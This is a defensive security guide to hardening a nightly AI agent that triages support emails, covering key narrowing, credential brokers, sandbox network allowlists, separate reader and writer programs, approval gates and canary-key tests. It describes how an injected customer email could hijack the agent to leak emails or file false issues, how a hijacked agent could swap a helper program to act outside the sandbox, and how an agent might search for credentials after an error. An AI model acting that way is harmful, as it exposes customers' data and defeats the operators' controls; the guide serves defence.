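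Alerts fail if people learn to ignore them, as METR's staff did before its key theft came to light. If our engineer set five alerts, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm on any night, she would get at least one false alarm on about 35 nights a year. She would do better with two alerts that are almost never wrong, such as one for a connection to an unknown host and one for a key used outside its scheduled hours, and with one named person who has to respond.

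The alerts should come from outside the agent, since an attacker who controls the agent can make it report that all is well. A separate monitor should also raise an alarm when the job fails to finish. Otherwise a crashed job looks the same as a night with no bug reports.

### Stopping the job and the key

When something goes wrong, deleting the cron entry on our engineer's server prevents tomorrow's run but doesn't end one already in progress. To end that run, she also has to kill the agent's process and any programs it started. Hosted schedules have a pause button, which is quicker.

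On Anthropic's hosted service, customers can pause a scheduled agent in one place and replace its key in Anthropic's vault. Neither step affects a copied key, which works until the engineer revokes it at the service that issued it, such as GitHub or Slack. After the Nx attack, GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct stolen secrets. Docker notes that more than 1,100 of them still worked at the time of the count, long after the malware had finished running on the affected machines.

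Whoever stops the job should revoke its keys before killing the process, or at the same moment, and investigate afterwards. Doing that quickly requires a list of the job's keys, where to revoke each one, and what else revoking it will break, but few people write such a list for something they built in an afternoon.

### Jobs that outlast their owner

Suppose our engineer leaves the company. Her accounts are closed, but nobody reviews her agent's keys, and the cron job keeps running. Locking her password on the server may not stop it, because cron can run her jobs without her logging in.

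Her four keys would behave differently. If the GitHub token belongs to her personal account, it loses access to the company's private repositories when the company removes her, and the job starts failing. The database password isn't tied to any one person, so it keeps working. The model key also keeps working, and if she once copied the `.env` file to her laptop for a test, she still has that key. Even if she means no harm, someone could steal the laptop.

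A failed job is the better outcome, because somebody might investigate. If the job continues to run, the agent keeps reading customers' emails with the production password and sending alerts to an address nobody reads. Colleagues may see the Slack summaries and assume someone is in charge.

The company could register each job under a team instead of a person, with a named owner and a date when the job stops unless someone renews it. Forgotten jobs would then end by themselves, but important ones might also stop unexpectedly, so the monitor should warn the team a week or two beforehand. When anyone leaves, their manager would review their jobs as well as their accounts, and replace every key they could have copied.

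### Approval in the morning

Most of what the 02:00 job produces could wait until nine for a person's approval. The agent can save each change as a proposal, like a staged write, for the person to accept or reject then. Anthropic says that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight that return finished code changes for engineers to review by morning.

People might also review better this way, because a morning list of four proposed issues is more like a plan than like the fiftieth request to run a shell command. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be about taste and not safety, but they show that people do read a question that is rare and describes something they care about.

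An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out. He had earlier built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to Slack for a person to approve or reject.

Some tools can now put off a single decision. *Auto Mode*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code, describes passing a request to an outside system, such as a Slack bot or an approval page, which can respond later. It also describes forwarding prompts to the user's phone. This is a poor choice for a job that runs at 02:00, because someone woken by a prompt is likely to approve it just to go back to sleep.

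When approval is deferred, the reviewer should see the exact change and the email that led to it, since the agent's own explanation may repeat what an attacker wrote. Proposals should also expire, because a change that made sense at 02:00 may be wrong by the afternoon. The agent must not hold a key that lets it make the change without approval, or an injected instruction could cause it to bypass review.

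## One nightly job rebuilt step by step

Our engineer can make her job safer one change at a time. After each change, she should work out what would happen in three events:

- Someone copies the agent's environment one night and uses the keys from another machine.
- A customer's email hijacks the agent during a run.
- The agent makes an honest mistake, such as deleting something to clear an error.

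At the moment, the thief could use every key except the database password, which doesn't work from outside the company's network. A hijacked agent could use all four, and an agent that made a bad enough mistake could do the same damage.

She starts by listing the four keys, what each one permits, where to revoke it, and which other programs use it.

### Removing the database password

The agent uses the database password only to fetch the day's emails, which ordinary code can do. She writes a script that runs five minutes earlier under a different user account. It logs in as `triage_reader`, the login that can read only support emails, and saves the new messages to a file the agent can read. The server's cron file now has two lines:

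```
55 1 * * *   mailfetch   /opt/triage/fetch-mail
0  2 * * *   triage      /opt/triage/run-agent
```

The agent also gets its own account, `triage`, instead of running under hers. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that an agent with a person's local account can impersonate that person and has broad access.

A thief who copies the environment variables no longer gets a database password. A hijacked agent can still leak the emails in the file, but the agent can't change the database, whether through an attack or by mistake.

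### Narrowing the other keys

She replaces the GitHub token with one that has these settings:

```
Repository access:   acme/app only
Permissions:         Issues (read and write)
Expires:             in 90 days
```

For Slack, she uses a webhook that posts to one channel. A thief could now read, edit and close issues and post false messages in that channel, but couldn't touch the code. The same limits apply to a hijacked agent, though it could still send the emails anywhere on the internet. The agent might also close the wrong issues by mistake, but she can reopen them.

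The job also gets its own model key with a $50 monthly cap. In all three events, model charges stay within that cap, and she can revoke the key without stopping the company's other work. If her provider can't cap individual keys, a separate account with a small prepaid balance would do much the same.

### Shortening the GitHub token's life

GitHub lets a company register an app and use its private key to request tokens that last an hour. The engineer keeps that private key in a third user account, where a small helper program gets a new token each night. The app's permissions should cover only issues in the one repository, because anyone who stole the private key could keep requesting tokens.

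A token copied at 02:00 would stop working by about 03:00. The expiry doesn't help with a hijack or a mistake. The model key and the Slack webhook stay static, because her server can't use workload identity.

This step achieves little here because the token can only affect issues. She could reasonably keep the 90-day token and spend the time elsewhere.

### Putting the keys behind a broker

Next she moves the agent into a Docker sandbox, where a broker adds the real keys to its requests:

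```
sbx secret set anthropic --sandbox triage
sbx secret set github --sandbox triage \
    --command /opt/triage-keys/new-github-token
```

The first command prompts her for the model key. The second makes Docker run her helper when it needs a GitHub token and reuse the token for 55 minutes, just under its one-hour lifetime. The helper must be outside every folder the agent can write to. Otherwise a hijacked agent could replace it with its own program, which Docker would run outside the sandbox.

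The Slack webhook doesn't work with this broker because the webhook's secret is part of its URL, and Docker inserts custom secrets only into headers. The agent therefore saves its summary to a file, and a separate script posts it to Slack.

Someone who copies the environment now gets only placeholders. A hijacked or mistaken agent can still use the GitHub token through the broker.

### Restricting destinations

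She sets the sandbox to refuse network connections by default, then allows two hosts:

```
permissions:
  network:
    allow: [api.anthropic.com, api.github.com]
```

NVIDIA's security testers consider it mandatory to block all connections except those to known-good locations. The engineer should keep her own list short, because Docker's built-in GitHub setting adds the token to requests to six domains, including one where people publish text snippets.

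A hijacked agent can no longer send the emails to an attacker's server. It could still copy them into an issue, but her tracker is private, so only colleagues would see them.

### Separating the reader from the writer

The agent no longer needs to open issues itself. It can save each one as a proposal:

```
{"title": "Export fails above 10,000 rows",
 "steps": "Open Reports, choose Export, select a large table",
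 "email_id": 48213}
```

At 02:30 an ordinary program, running under its own account, reads the proposals. It holds the GitHub token and the Slack webhook, and all it can do is open issues in this format and post their titles to Slack. It first checks for anything unusual:

```
def unusual(p):
    text = p["title"] + p["steps"]
    return len(text) > 700 or "@" in text or "http" in text

hold = len(proposals) > 5 or any(unusual(p) for p in proposals)
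```

If `hold` is true, the program opens no issues, and the proposals wait until someone looks at them in the morning. An attacker could get around the text checks, for instance by writing an address without the @ sign, but the limit of five short issues is harder to evade.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, also recommends separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles. The agencies add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

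After this change, a hijacked agent can add at most five short false bug reports a night without approval, and an ordinary mistake produces a poor bug report. Both kinds of report are easy to close.

The bug reports still contain text written by strangers. If the company also ran an agent that took the top bug each night and tried to fix it, a malicious email could reach that agent through an issue. The writer program should label these issues as coming from outside, and a person should read each one before a coding agent works on it.

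### The results and the order

Each row of the table includes the changes above it. The times are rough guesses for someone who knows the server but hasn't used these tools before.

| Change | Someone copies the environment | An email hijacks the agent | The agent makes an honest mistake | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Can rewrite every repository, post widely on Slack and spend up to the company's cap | Can also copy or empty the production database | Could delete code or production data | None |
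| Remove the database password | Gets no database password | Can leak the day's emails but can't query the database | Can't damage the database | 2 hours |
| Narrow GitHub and Slack | Can change issues and post in one channel | Can do the same and leak emails | Can change the wrong issues | 30 minutes |
| Separate, capped model key | Can spend at most $50 a month | Same cap | A runaway loop stops at the cap | 15 minutes |
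| One-hour GitHub token | Loses GitHub access within an hour | No change | No change | Half a day |
| Broker | Gets only placeholders | Can use the GitHub token only through the broker | No change | Half a day |
| Restrict destinations | No change | Can put emails in a private issue but can't send them to an outside server | Requests to other hosts fail | 1 hour |
| Separate writer, with unusual changes held | No change | Can add up to five short false reports a night | Can add up to five poor reports a night | 1 day |

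The first three changes take about three hours and prevent most of the damage, so she should make them first. She should probably build the separate writer next, although it comes last in the table. Once the writer holds the GitHub token, the agent no longer needs it, and the short-lived token and the broker matter less.

The separate writer also lets her remove the agent's shell. Her program could send the emails to the model, save the reply as proposals and do nothing else. Since the model couldn't read the environment, leaving a capped model key there would be fairly safe. If she wants the agent to search the code for the cause of each bug, it will need more tools, and the sandbox, broker and network limits will be worth the effort again.

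### With a home server and one hour

Someone running a personal agent at home can skip the broker and the separate writer. The first job is to give the agent its own account:

```
sudo useradd --system --create-home nightly
sudo install -o nightly -m 600 agent.env /home/nightly/.env
sudo crontab -u nightly -e
chmod 700 ~
```

These commands create the account, copy in a key file that only the account can read, open its schedule for editing, and close the owner's home folder to other users. The owner then deletes the original key file and the old cron entry. This takes about fifteen minutes.

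The owner should spend most of the remaining time deleting keys the job doesn't use, replacing the others with the narrowest ones available, and setting a low cap on the model key. The last ten minutes are for revoking the old keys and writing down where to revoke the new ones.

A thief or a hijacked agent could still use whatever keys remain, so none of them should give access to a mailbox or anything else whose loss would seriously harm the owner. Anyone who already uses Docker Sandboxes can run `sbx secret import`, which copies keys from environment variables into Docker's store, and then delete the originals.

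The owner also shouldn't put a control page for the agent on the public internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, METR suspects that its attacker found the researcher's application through certificate transparency lists, which are public records of new web certificates. The attacker may have searched them for site names that suggested language models or agents.

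### For a team on a hosted platform

A team can get several of these changes from a platform's settings. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent starts with read-only access, a separate job opens the issues, and a firewall limits destinations by default. Claude can log in through workload identity, so the team doesn't need to store a model key. To hold every proposal for approval, the team adds a gate:

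```
engine: claude
safe-outputs:
  needs: [approval-gate]
  create-issue:
    max: 5
jobs:
  approval-gate:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    needs: detection
    environment: triage-review
    steps:
      - run: echo "Approved"
```

The team names the reviewers for `triage-review` in GitHub's settings, and the writing job waits until one of them approves. GitHub enforces the wait, so the agent can't bypass it. GitHub's automatic threat check runs first, so reviewers see only proposals that passed. The team should check that its plan includes required reviewers for private repositories, since not all plans do.

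GitHub's machines can't reach the company's database, so the mail script could copy the emails each night into a private repository with no code in it. The script would need a token that can write to that repository, so the team should keep nothing else valuable there. GitHub's filter for untrusted content would probably not help, because it checks who posted the content and the emails would arrive under the team's own account.

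The team also has to watch for changes to the workflow. GitHub warns that an owner can give the agent direct write permission or add custom jobs, and the limits on proposed changes don't apply to either.

### Replacing a key without breaking the job

GitHub lets our engineer have two tokens at once, so she can rotate hers without missing a run. Before revoking the old one, she should check when it was last used. If another program uses it only once a month, she'll have to wait at least a month to be sure she has found every program that needs it.

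Database passwords are harder to replace. A PostgreSQL login has only one password, so changing it would immediately break every program that shares the login. The separate `triage_reader` login avoids this problem. Once the mail script works, she can block the old login without deleting it:

```
ALTER ROLE triage NOLOGIN;
```

If the billing report fails the next morning, she can restore the login with `ALTER ROLE triage LOGIN;` while she creates a separate one for the report. Blocking a login doesn't end sessions that are already open, so she should close those too.

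With Docker's broker, she enters the new key using the same command as before, and running sandboxes use it without a restart. She should be careful when deleting a key stored for a single sandbox, because Docker then switches to any key for the same service that is available to every sandbox. Deleting a narrow GitHub token could therefore give the agent a broad one without warning.

If a key has leaked, she should revoke it first and accept that the job may miss a night.

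### Testing with dummy credentials

To test for leaks, she can put a fake key, `canary-5d20-not-a-key`, in the agent's environment under a tempting name such as `BACKUP_TOKEN`. After a week, she searches the transcripts, error logs, issues and Slack messages for it. If she finds it, a real key could have leaked the same way.

To test the broker, she registers the dummy for a web server she controls:

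```
printf 'canary-5d20-not-a-key' | sbx secret set-custom \
    --sandbox triage --host test.acme.example \
    --env TEST_KEY --header X-Test-Key --value-stdin
```

Docker prints a placeholder. She temporarily allows the sandbox to connect to the test server and to a second server she controls, then sends the placeholder in that header to both from inside the sandbox. The test server should receive the dummy, and the second server should receive only the placeholder. As in Corvic's FRED experiment, she would learn little from the second result without the first.

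Emailing the agent malicious instructions would mainly test the model. To test the limits, she should take the agent's place, with a shell in the sandbox, and try what an attacker would want:

- Connect to a site that isn't on the list. The connection should fail.
- Open the folder that contains the key helper. The sandbox should have no such folder.
- Save twenty proposals that contain an invented customer's email address. The writer should hold them all.
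- With a token like the job's, try to add a file to an empty test repository. GitHub should refuse, but opening an issue in the permitted repository should work.

Our engineer can leave a decoy key in place after the tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends honeytokens, which are decoys placed where no legitimate user would go, to give early warning of outside attackers. A decoy key that raises an alert when someone tries it could also reveal that the engineer's own agent had searched for credentials after a login error.

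She should repeat the tests whenever she changes the job's keys, network rules or tools.

### Comparing the job with official guidance

The rebuilt job is close to what the NCSC recommends in its interim advice on agents. The agency published the advice on 20 August 2026 and will eventually replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, the fewest permissions it needs and the shortest-lived credentials that will work. It also suggests proxies that add credentials to requests, and networks that refuse connections by default. Its four levels of network limits range from unrestricted access to no outside access with a locally hosted model. The rebuilt job falls between the two because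 it has to send emails to a model provider.

The NCSC also suggests running experiments during office hours before moving to nights and weekends. Our engineer could set the timer to 14:00 for the first few weeks. She might not catch a bad command in time, but she would be there to stop the job and revoke its keys.

In May, the NCSC, the Australian Signals Directorate and other foreign counterparts published stricter joint guidance. They tell organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Support emails contain customers' private details, so a strict reading might rule out the job even after the rebuild. The agencies also want a central system to check an agent's identity and permissions on every request, and fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. Our engineer can't fully comply, because GitHub and Slack decide how their customers log in.

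The joint guidance calls for credentials that expire when the job ends, but it doesn't mention brokers or explain what to do when a service offers only a permanent key. It also lists network connections among the actions that may need a person's approval. Someone is unlikely to be available to give that approval at 02:00, so a fixed list of permitted hosts is the practical substitute.

NIST has not issued rules for agents' credentials. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project, and NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April. NIST has since published a summary of the responses and still invites comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

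Fisher and Galluzzo based their post partly on those comments. They criticize API keys for giving broad access that the owner can't narrow, which is true of many keys but not of our engineer's GitHub token. They also object that a key doesn't prove who is using it, and that does apply to her token. They recommend a standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which requires a program to prove that it holds a matching private key each time it uses a token. A copied token would be useless without the private key, but the service has to support the standard.

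The NIST paper is also more cautious about human approval than the joint guidance is, because people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking. Our engineer's rule of holding only unusual proposals is a reasonable compromise, provided it holds few enough that she still reads them.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, has a 2026 Top 10 for agentic applications. The joint guidance lists it as further reading and recommends OWASP's work for identifying threats before deployment. The agencies caution that an earlier OWASP list, the 2025 Top 10 for language models, focuses on weaknesses in the models and may miss attacks unique to agents.
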